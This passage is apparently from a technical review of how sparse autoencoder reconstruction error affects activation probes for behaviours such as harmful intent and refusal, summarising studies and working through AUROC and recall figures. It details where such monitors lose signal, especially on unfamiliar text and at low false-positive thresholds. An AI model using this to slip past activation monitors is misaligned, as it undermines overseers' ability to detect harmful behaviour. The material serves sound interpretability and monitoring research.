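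Other readers proposed explanations that would make the result less worrying for SAEs. One was that later layers read the activation along particular directions and filter out small disturbances. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, so a random disturbance typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction and changes the activation very little along each direction that matters. But when an SAE leaves out one latent, its whole error lies along one of those directions. If this explanation is right, the damage suggests that the SAE has found directions the model uses. Gurnee replied that every reconstruction would then do unusual damage, whereas the damage varies widely between tokens.

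Another explanation was that random points are an unfair comparison, because a random vector lies mostly along directions in which the model rarely receives any signal. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reran the test with disturbances that vary the way real activations do. These generally did damage closer to that of the reconstructions, and nearly the same at layer 6, but the results varied considerably between layers.

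So SAE errors probably aren't much more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size. This explains most of what was surprising about Gurnee's result, but it doesn't mean the error is noise. Removing the error affects the model about as much as moving the activation part of the way towards one from a different text.

The reconstructions also contain most of what affects the model's later state. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2 (2024)* moved activations gradually towards a different, target activation until the model's later state changed abruptly. Moving them towards the SAE's reconstruction of that target gave almost the same result, though the abrupt change came slightly later along the path. The experiment tested large changes, so an SAE could pass it and still lose a small component that a particular behaviour depends on.

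### Half of the error is a linear function of the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It uses publicly available SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations from the Pile. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear regression on 150,000 of these to predict the error from the activation, then tested it on the remainder:

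ε = Bx + c + n

B is a matrix, c is a constant vector and n is the part the regression fails to predict. Bx + c is called the linear error, and n is called the nonlinear error.

If the error were noise unrelated to x, the regression would predict none of it. Suppose instead that the SAE has no latent for the third entry of the activation and reconstructs (x₁, x₂, x₃) as (x₁, x₂, 0). The error is then (0, 0, x₃), a linear function of x, so the regression predicts it perfectly. Engels and colleagues found that the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, which they summarise as about half. They conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces (sets of directions).

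A separate regression used the activation to predict only the squared length of the error, and explained 70% to 95% of its variance. This means an activation can help estimate how badly the SAE will reconstruct it. The token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss were all much worse predictors, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better than the activation. Larger SAEs also tend to have their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

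Shrinkage could also produce a predictable error. If x̂ = 0.9x, then ε = 0.1x, which is linear in x. Reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, were about 10% shorter than the activations. But shrinkage was not the only source of the predictable error, because the error predicted by the regression would then have a cosine near 1 with x, and the cosine was about 0.5.

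In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with L0 held fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues infer that the extra latents in a wider SAE capture features that a narrower one leaves in its linear error. Extending the trend suggests that some linear error would remain even at very large widths. In other layers, nonlinear error declined slightly with width, so it may not be constant in every layer, though few SAEs were available there. Allowing more active latents also reduced nonlinear error.

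Engels and colleagues checked whether the split reflects a real difference by training a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are in the expected direction but aren't large. An SAE could still find interpretable latents in the nonlinear error, so that part has some structure too.

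They then ran the model with one part of the error added back to the reconstruction. Each part recovered some of the lost cross-entropy, roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than expected. The model therefore uses both parts. There is evidence that the error affects particular outputs as well as average loss. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that traced the effects of individual features on a model's performance and found that a significant amount of the effect passed through the reconstruction error.

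### What each part does to a behaviour direction

Rearranging the regression shows how the errors affect a reading along a behaviour direction w. Since x̂ = x − ε,

w·x̂ = w·x − w·Bx − w·c − w·n

The term w·Bx changes the reading systematically. For example, if w·Bx = 0.4 (w·x), the linear error removes 40% of every difference along w, including the gap between two classes. If w·Bx = w·x, it removes the whole gap. Bx can also bring other directions into the reading, which then mixes the behaviour with something else. The constant w·c is the same for both classes, so it cancels out of the gap.

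The nonlinear term w·n acts more like noise. Least-squares regression makes n uncorrelated with every entry of x on the text used for the fit, so w·n scatters the readings without consistently raising or lowering them as w·x increases. In this simplified picture, linear error reduces the retained share of a direction, and nonlinear error makes the classes overlap more. This is only approximate for refusal or harmful intent, because Engels and colleagues fitted their regressions on the Pile, and n could have different averages on harmful and harmless chat prompts, which would also change the gap.

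A wider dictionary might recover a direction from the linear error, but the middle-layer results give little reason to expect it to reduce the nonlinear error unless L0 also rises.

### Where the error comes from

The simplest source of reconstruction error is a feature that the dictionary lacks. The number of latents is limited, so a feature may not get one if leaving it out adds little to the total squared error. Other latents may partly reproduce its direction, and the rest goes into the error. Rare concepts are an important case, discussed further in the section on why dictionaries miss behaviours.

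Shrinkage occurs even when the right latent exists. The earlier example with one latent extends to any true strength s and penalty λ, where training settles at

z = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2

In this simplified case, the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose the largest share of their strength. With λ = 1, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, while a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. A behaviour that many weak latents represent together could lose much more than the average loss of length suggests. JumpReLU and TopK designs avoid this penalty, but the Gemma Scope measurement shows that their reconstructions can still be too short.

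Some of what the model represents may be dense, meaning present on nearly every token. Suppose a component varies independently along 20 directions on every token. Reconstructing it accurately would normally take about 20 active latents per token, a third of those used by an SAE with an L0 of 60. An SAE can reduce its total error by reconstructing such a component roughly, or not at all, and using the latents elsewhere. Engels and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found a constant term in the error that didn't disappear with increasing width, and suspected that dense structure caused it. If the dense component is low-rank, meaning it spans only a few directions, an SAE could carry it through a separate linear channel that doesn't count towards sparsity, a new design that Engels and colleagues suggest.

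Other structure may not be a sum of separate directions. Engels and others earlier found circular representations in language models, where the position around a circle carries the information. Suppose an SAE has eight latents spaced evenly around such a circle and can use only one at a time. A point halfway between two latents is 22.5° from the nearer one, so even with that latent at its best strength, about 15% of the point's squared length stays in the error. More latents would reduce this error, but the SAE would then need many latents to describe a single feature.

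The encoder can also choose the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the Gemma Scope decoder directions but replacing the encoder with an optimisation method that used the same number of latents. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. A better encoder for the same dictionary therefore seems unlikely to remove most of the error.

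### How a few large activations use up the latents

In some models, a few tokens have activations with enormous values in a small number of entries. These values, called massive activations, help the model use certain tokens as attention sinks, which receive attention from many positions. They can put nearly all of the variance in the activations along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

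An SAE that reconstructs PC1 well gets a high explained variance even if it does badly everywhere else. Write w₁ for PC1's share of the variance. If the error along PC1 is negligible, then

FVU outside PC1 ≈ (total FVU) / (1 − w₁)

For example, if PC1 has 99% of the variance and the total FVU is 0.2%, the SAE fails to explain about 20% of the variance outside PC1. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A behaviour direction at right angles to PC1 would be entirely in the part of the variance that the SAEs reconstruct badly.

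Massive activations also take latents away from other content. The paper's SAEs can use 64 latents per token, and on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of these were partly aligned with PC1 in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These latents also have components outside PC1, which cancel when the SAE adds them up. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation, so that latent can look important to the model without corresponding to any concept. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start.

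The fix is to subtract the PC1 component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models tested. Most of GPT-2's improvement was on ordinary tokens, so the latents devoted to PC1 had affected more than the few tokens with massive activations.

Not every SAE has this problem. For Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, the error outside PC1 was only 2 to 5% higher than the total FVU. It was about twice the total FVU for Gemma Scope 2 and nearly 99 times the total for Qwen Scope. The difference for Qwen Scope almost disappeared after the researchers removed extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Explained variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes and how they were scaled.

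Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, describe a related problem that involves many more tokens. An encoder scores a latent with the inner product of its encoder direction and the activation:

w·x = |w| |x| cos(w, x)

If two activations point in the same direction but one is twice as long, the longer one's score is twice as high. The model makes little use of this difference in length because it rescales the activation before each attention or MLP block. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as swapping lengths.

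One study trained SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so tokens with long activations can take latents from the others. It compared the standard SAE with one whose scores depend mainly on the cosine. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine SAE. When these unmatched latents fired, 86% of the time it was on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, compared with about 25% if length had no influence.

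The paper also reports that the standard SAE's reconstructions of those tokens were 9.5 times as long as the original activations. This is hard to reconcile with the SAE's explained variance of 77%. Such a reconstruction has an error at least 8.5 times as long as the activation, and errors of that size on a quarter of tokens would make the overall explained variance strongly negative. The paper attributes the mismatch to low variance within this group of tokens, but that doesn't explain the reported lengths. The evidence about which latents are active is easier to rely on because it doesn't depend on this figure.

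Switching to the cosine score improved the dictionary on most tests of individual latents. A probe using only the best single latent averaged 81% accuracy across eight classification tasks, compared with 67% for the standard SAE. The improvement was only 3.4 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B, and the standard SAE did better on sentiment. The cosine score also lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use an older form of normalisation. Naihin and Stambler didn't test JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope.

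### Does a better reconstruction preserve more behaviour?

The cosine and standard SAEs in that experiment had almost identical explained variance, and inserting either into the model changed its predictions by almost the same amount. But one had far more latents that matched recognisable concepts, which comparing their explained variance would not have revealed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. SAEs that explained 71% of the variance recovered only 9% of those features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs often had similar reconstruction scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. A random network has learned no behaviours, so a good score doesn't by itself show that an SAE has captured learned behaviour.

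In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), Ma, Mei and Sala compared six SAEs for the same location in Gemma-3 1B and asked whether the effects of individual latents predict their combined effect. In their standard procedure, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt and measured the model's output each time. They then fitted a formula that adds up one effect per latent and tested it on subsets left out of the fit.

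Sign error is how often the formula predicts the wrong direction of change. Selection regret is how far the subset that the formula picks as best falls short of the actual best subset. The table shows the rank correlations of these two errors with the FVU on each prompt, and with SAR, the share of variation in the output that the additive formula fails to explain.

| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | FVU and regret | SAR and sign error | SAR and regret |
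|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the right name | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

FVU barely tracked either error. Where it was slightly related to sign error, prompts with worse reconstruction had fewer sign errors. SAR tracked the errors better, partly as expected, because it is derived from the same formula's predictions.

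Ma and colleagues subtract selected latents from the original activation and leave everything else in place, including the reconstruction error, so any behaviour direction in the error reaches the later layers in every run. The correlations also pool prompts from all six SAEs, which mixes differences between prompts with differences between SAEs. The result shows that a low FVU doesn't make the joint effects of latents predictable, but it leaves open whether reconstruction quality affects behaviour and how much of a behaviour would remain if the model received only the reconstruction.

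### Training on the model's output

Since the squared error is an imperfect guide to what the model uses, an alternative is to train the SAE on the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues call this end-to-end training. They insert the reconstruction into the model, let the remaining layers run, and adjust only the SAE to minimise

L = KL divergence between the two sets of predictions + φ × (sum of latent strengths)

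where φ sets the price of using latents. The loss has no term for the difference between x and x̂. An SAE trained in this way can ignore variation that doesn't affect the output and use its latents for what does.

It could also reach the right output through different computations in the later layers. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained another version with a penalty for changing the activations at every later layer. The table compares SAEs of all three kinds, with similar L0, at layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

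| Training | L0 | Increase in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 |

For L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions increased loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Making the standard dictionary larger or training it on twice as much text didn't noticeably close the gap. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

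The plain end-to-end SAE was much worse than the standard SAE at reconstructing the activation, and the activations at later layers also differed more from the originals. It learned quite different latents when trained from different random starts, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions. The version with the extra penalty was more consistent across random starts, and its later activations were about as accurate as the standard SAE's, though its reconstruction at layer 6 was still worse.

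Whether end-to-end training helps an investigator probably depends on the training text. Braun and colleagues trained on web pages, which pushed their end-to-end SAEs to preserve directions that affect predictions on web pages. In one example, the standard SAE faithfully reconstructed a direction with little effect on those predictions, but the end-to-end SAE with the extra penalty did not. An end-to-end SAE for a chat model could drop the refusal direction in the same way if it were trained on such text.

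## What does reconstruction do to the separation between behaviour classes?

A classifier may still separate harmful requests from harmless ones when the reconstruction keeps only half of a behaviour direction. Its accuracy depends on the gap between the two class averages and how widely examples scatter around them, and an SAE can change both. Published comparisons mostly find that probes do worse with an SAE than without one. The drop in performance can be too small to notice on text like the probe's training data but much larger on unfamiliar text.

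### The gap and the spread

Take the readings w·x along a direction w for examples with and without the behaviour. The separation between the classes is

d′ = (gap between the class averages) / (standard deviation within each class)

If the readings in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, d′ also determines the AUROC. Draw one example from each class and subtract the negative example's reading from the positive one's. The average difference equals the gap, and its standard deviation is √2 times the spread, because the variances of two independent readings add. The positive example scores higher when the difference is above zero, which has the probability

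AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The table applies the two formulas to one set of activations and two possible reconstructions.

| Readings | Gap | Spread | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Reconstruction with a smaller gap | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Reconstruction with a smaller gap and spread | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.96 |

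Both reconstructions shrink the gap between the behaviour classes by 40%. The classes overlap more than before in one reconstruction but less in the other, where the spread within each class shrinks by more than 40%.

The spread can shrink because a reading along w normally includes things unrelated to the behaviour, such as the topic of the prompt. If the SAE has no latents for these, they go into the error and the readings on x̂ vary less. An SAE that halved every reading would halve both the gap and the spread, so its retained share would be 50% but d′ and the AUROC would be unchanged. Nonlinear error instead widens the spread by adding scatter.

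### Why the best classifier on x̂ cannot beat the best on x

The SAE computes x̂ from x alone, so running the SAE first turns any classifier on x̂ into a classifier on x. The best possible classifier on x is therefore at least as good as the best possible one on x̂.

The AUROC of 0.96 in the table is consistent with this because the original 0.92 comes from one fixed direction, and another way of using x may separate the classes better. In that example, the error has the remaining 0.8 of the gap. If the reconstruction and the error vary independently along w within each class, their variances add up to the original variance of 1, so the error has a variance of 0.75 and a spread of about 0.87. Its d′ is therefore 0.8/0.87, or about 0.92, and its AUROC is about 0.74.

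The original reading adds these two parts with equal weight, which gives the noisier part too much influence. Weighting each part by its gap divided by its variance gives a d′ of √(2.4² + 0.92²), or 2.57, and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.96 for the reconstruction alone. This weighting requires the error as well as the reconstruction.

A linear probe on x̂ can separate the classes better than any linear probe on x, because the encoder isn't linear. Suppose harmful requests concern either fraud or violence, and the SAE has a latent for each, with perpendicular directions. Each harmful request has a reading of 3 along the direction for its topic. All other readings are background that varies between −2 and 1.

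No straight line separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Both (3, −2) and (−2, 3) can be harmful requests, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), can be a harmless one. A JumpReLU SAE with both thresholds at 1 sets the background to zero, so harmful requests become (3, 0) or (0, 3) and harmless ones become (0, 0). A linear probe on these reconstructions makes no mistakes. A nonlinear classifier on x could do equally well by checking whether either reading exceeds 2.

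Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that superposition creates this kind of problem for linear probes. They estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method could recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical activation has a few thousand dimensions, which by that estimate is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. SAE probes could therefore have an advantage over linear probes on activations if the SAE has learned the right directions.

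### Four probe tests

One way to test an SAE is to train a probe on the original activations and apply it unchanged to the reconstructions. This frozen probe measures whether the reconstructions preserve the separation along one direction. If its AUROC falls, another direction in the reconstructions may still separate the classes. The probe's accuracy can also fall when its AUROC doesn't. For example, if the SAE lowers every probe score by 1, the examples keep the same ranking, but some drop below the probe's original threshold.

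Training a new probe on the reconstructions tests whether any direction in x̂ separates the classes. A high score doesn't show that the original direction survived, because the new probe may rely on another cue that correlates with the behaviour in the training data. If the frozen original probe fails and the new one succeeds, the reconstructions still contain information that predicts the behaviour, but not along the original probe's direction.

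A probe trained on the errors shows whether ε contains information about the behaviour, but its score doesn't measure how much x̂ has lost. If reconstruction only shrinks x, as in x̂ = 0.9x, probes on x, x̂ and ε all have the same AUROC, because multiplying the readings by a positive number doesn't change their order. A high score on the errors is evidence that the SAE leaves out something related to the behaviour, though x̂ may contain the same information.

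The remaining test trains a probe on k latents, usually those whose average strength differs most between the classes. With k = 1 it is close to what an auditor does when looking for "the deception latent". A poor score here may have nothing to do with the reconstruction error. For any probe direction w,

w·x̂ = w·b_dec + sum of zⱼ (w·dⱼ) over all latents j

so every linear probe on x̂ is also a linear probe on the full list of latents. If the refitted probe does well and the probe on k latents does badly, the information is in the reconstruction but those k latents don't capture it.

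*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the model's 256-dimensional representation predicted the angular error in reconstructing a neutrino event with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the paper's validation criteria for that task. This result does not show whether a probe on the SAE's reconstructions would have worked.

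### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They expected probes on a few SAE latents to generalise better than probes on whole activations, because a sparse probe has fewer ways to learn accidental features of its training data.

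They read activations at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca. For the out-of-distribution test, they used harmful requests from AdvBench, an internal chat dataset, and a set of toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

Smith and colleagues made both sets harder by adding jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply, to harmful prompts. They also changed some prompts to make the request innocent while keeping the harmful wording. The training prompts used four jailbreaks, including role-play and a string of adversarial text, and the out-of-distribution prompts used two others. In the innocent training prompts, the model had to count the words in a text or ignore one instruction in a list. In the innocent out-of-distribution prompts, it had to repeat the text in capitals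 or find synonyms. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and just over 0.999 out of distribution. For the refitted test, the researchers trained probes on the reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these probes did.

| SAE | Training loss of performance | Test loss | Out-of-distribution loss |
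|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The post labels these figures only as differences in performance, but they are presumably differences in AUROC, which it uses to evaluate the original probe. The performance loss with Gemma Scope is about 27 times as large out of distribution as on the ordinary test set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the out-of-distribution loss by about a fifth and slightly increased the other losses.

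The post's summary describes probes on reconstructions as "significantly worse" out of distribution, while its results section describes them as generally "slightly worse". Either description is defensible, because an AUROC of about 0.95 is still high but means the probe ranks about 5% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with less than 0.1% for the original probe. The post reports no significance test for the difference, so "significantly" is best read as describing its size.

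Single latents did much worse and, according to the summary, failed even to fit the training set. The best single latent improved after chat fine-tuning and in some cases came close to the original probe. Combining latents helped more. According to the summary, fitting the training data took about 20 latents, while according to the results section, five or more largely closed the gap. Choosing the latents by mean difference or by sparse regression gave similar results. With either method, probes on several latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but generalised less well than the original probe.

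The latents did help clean the data. One of those that best separated the two classes activated on question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such formatting differences before running the comparison. This also helped the original probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison probably understates the SAE's contribution.

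### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons for the poor results, and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't give a sparse probe what it needs.
- It may be such a combination, but the SAE hasn't learned the basic concepts cleanly.
- Important directions may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
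- The SAE may represent misleading cues as well as it represents the real ones, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

Better SAEs might solve the problem if the concepts are unclean or the directions are missing. If harmful intent can't be expressed simply in terms of basic concepts, the problem is with the method itself. If the latents pick up misleading cues, pruning those latents would address it, but the researchers had in effect already done this by cleaning the data.

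Missing or badly learned directions are a more natural explanation for the 0.048 drop on reconstructions than the complexity of harmful intent. A probe on x̂ can use every latent, and if the SAE were perfect, x̂ would equal x and the probe would lose nothing, however complicated the concept. The concept's complexity could still explain why probes on a few latents do badly.

A reader raised a different objection, that the SAE might have learned the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could be close to the benchmark's definition but not identical. A supervised probe would then have an advantage because it learns the benchmark's definition directly. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human label. This would be a fairer test of latents. The result for reconstructions would still stand, because it shows that useful information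 about the human label was harder to read from x̂ than from the original activations.

### How a near-perfect score hides a loss

AUROC barely changes when the classes are already far apart. The table applies the earlier formula and adds the recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of harmful examples that a probe catches when its threshold flags 1% of harmless ones. If both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, this recall is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

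| d′ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |

Halving d′ from 6 to 3 lowers the AUROC by less than 0.02, but the probe goes from catching almost every harmful example to missing a quarter of them. Halving d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUROC by 0.16.

If the DeepMind scores were normally distributed, an out-of-distribution drop from 0.999 to 0.951 would correspond to d′ falling from 4.4 to 2.3 and recall at 1% false positives falling from about 98% to about 50%. Real scores may not be normal, so these figures are rough, but they show how much a loss of 0.048 can matter for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

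The small loss on familiar prompts is harder to interpret because the original probe's reported AUROC of 1.0 is compatible with a d′ of 5 or of 10. The AUROC of 0.998 on reconstructions corresponds to a d′ of about 4.1, so the SAE could have removed a small part of the separation or more than half of it.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a real difference that AUROC missed. They compared training sets with many negative examples to balanced ones on a spam-detection task. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the five best probes' average recall at 1% false positives by 0.015, but their average AUROC did not change to three decimal places.

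The same effect can appear in synthetic data, where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained linear probes to detect 4,096 such features. Their average AUROC was 0.9999, and their average F1, which combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1, was 0.974. The best SAE design had a probing F1 of about 0.88. Judged by AUROC alone, the linear probes seem to have no room to improve, but they still make errors at a fixed threshold. The labels in this experiment are correct by construction, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes.

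### A comparison on 113 datasets

Harmful intent is one task, and it could be unusually hard for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement implies another. They probed Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, reading the last token of each prompt, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

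Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the classes. They compared these with five methods that worked on the original activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the best method using validation data rather than test data, once from the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC between the two choices shows how much a researcher would gain from having an SAE.

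With plenty of balanced data, the validation step chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, so they also tested conditions where a small set of meaningful latents might help. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

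They also trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on altered versions of eight datasets. Some versions were in another language, some had harder examples of the same task, and others changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the activations usually generalised better than the SAE probes.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The 0.64 may not reflect any response to living rooms, because a latent described as responding to laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the same French test.

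Removing irrelevant latents recovered little of the lost performance on three tasks where the SAE probes had generalised badly. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance on these tasks, then kept only the top one. This raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in data. At least for these tasks, the main problem was that the relevant latents themselves didn't carry over to the new data.

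Higher L0 improved the SAE probes, while the number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Tyagi and Heimersheim report a similar pattern for Gemma-2-9B, where an SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408. This fits the earlier finding that more active latents reduce nonlinear error. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on a smaller Gemma model and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

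These experiments tested selected latents but never ran a probe on the reconstruction x̂, so they don't measure how much information went into the reconstruction error. If a concept is spread over 500 latents, the reconstruction could preserve it perfectly and a probe on 128 latents could still miss it. Using a fixed layer may also favour ordinary probes, which can combine many weak signals at that layer even if the clearest latent for a concept is at another.

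### Whether a question has an answer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept: whether the model can answer a question from the information available to it. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and its largest Gemma Scope SAEs (131,000 latents) at layers 20 and 31. They searched for predictive latents with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages followed by questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the passage.

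On 1,800 further SQuAD examples, the best single latents at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a linear probe on the activations. The researchers then tested the same latents and probes on four other datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | 484 | The passage lacks the information |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | The passage doesn't settle a yes-or-no question |
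| Equations | 2,000 | The final equation contains an unknown variable |
| Celebrities | 600 | The person named isn't famous |

Neither the sparse autoencoder latents nor the linear probe did consistently better. Both did well on equations at layer 31. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few did considerably better on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. The probe's results on unfamiliar datasets varied a lot when the researchers changed its training examples, so a single comparison could have favoured either method by luck.

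Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets, where the best single latent usually did about as well as any group. Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the right latents. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy on each, but these weren't the latents they had selected using SQuAD. The SAE had useful latents for each kind of unanswerable question, but perhaps no single latent for unanswerability in general.

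This failure differs from the one with harmful intent. Individual latents contained some of the information, but labelled data from one domain didn't identify the latents that would work in another. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, Heindrich and colleagues didn't test reconstructions, so their results can't show how much the error contributed.

### When SAE probes come out ahead

Tillman and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used a version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, 64 of them active per token in training. They trained the SAE on ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, detect wrong answers to factual questions, and judge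 whether film reviews were positive.

One method was to take each latent's highest strength anywhere in the passage, a step called max-pooling, and train a probe on about 1,000 of these maxima. This probe outperformed probes trained on the original activations. A third method, asking the model about the category before reading its activations, did better still but takes more compute.

Pooling could explain part of the SAE's advantage. If one sentence in a long conversation is violent, a latent for violence is active there, and taking the latent's maximum across tokens preserves that signal. Taking the maximum of each entry of the original activations is much less useful, because an individual entry rarely corresponds to a concept. A probe on the last token depends on the model having carried the information forward to that token.

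Kantamneni and colleagues examined this effect on 60 of their datasets. Last-token SAE probes beat last-token probes on the activations 2.2% of the time, and max-pooled SAE probes beat them 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Tillman and Mossing describe probes on the last token and on max-pooled activations, so learning which tokens to attend to might have narrowed their gap too.

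How much pooling helps also depends on the task. Smith and colleagues found that it helped only slightly, and suggest that the model had already gathered the information about harmful intent at the token that ends the user's turn.

Tillman and Mossing also pooled the encoder's raw scores before the SAE set small ones to zero, which worked just as well. Those raw scores are linear functions of the original activation, so they can include information that the SAE leaves out of x̂. This suggests that the encoder's directions are useful for classification even without a faithful reconstruction.

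Barin-Pacela and colleagues reported a similar result in 2026. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation, and learned the dictionary by a related method. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, this was the only unsupervised method they tested that beat probes on the original activations. It also beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B. A sparse description can therefore improve a linear probe, although the SAEs in that comparison didn't.

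### Why the loss may appear only on unfamiliar text

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise stops being a problem with enough training data. Spurious correlations and true signal both predict the labels on text like the training data, so an ordinary test set can't be used to distinguish them. An SAE that damages the true signal but preserves a spurious correlation may therefore look harmless until the probe is tested on different data.

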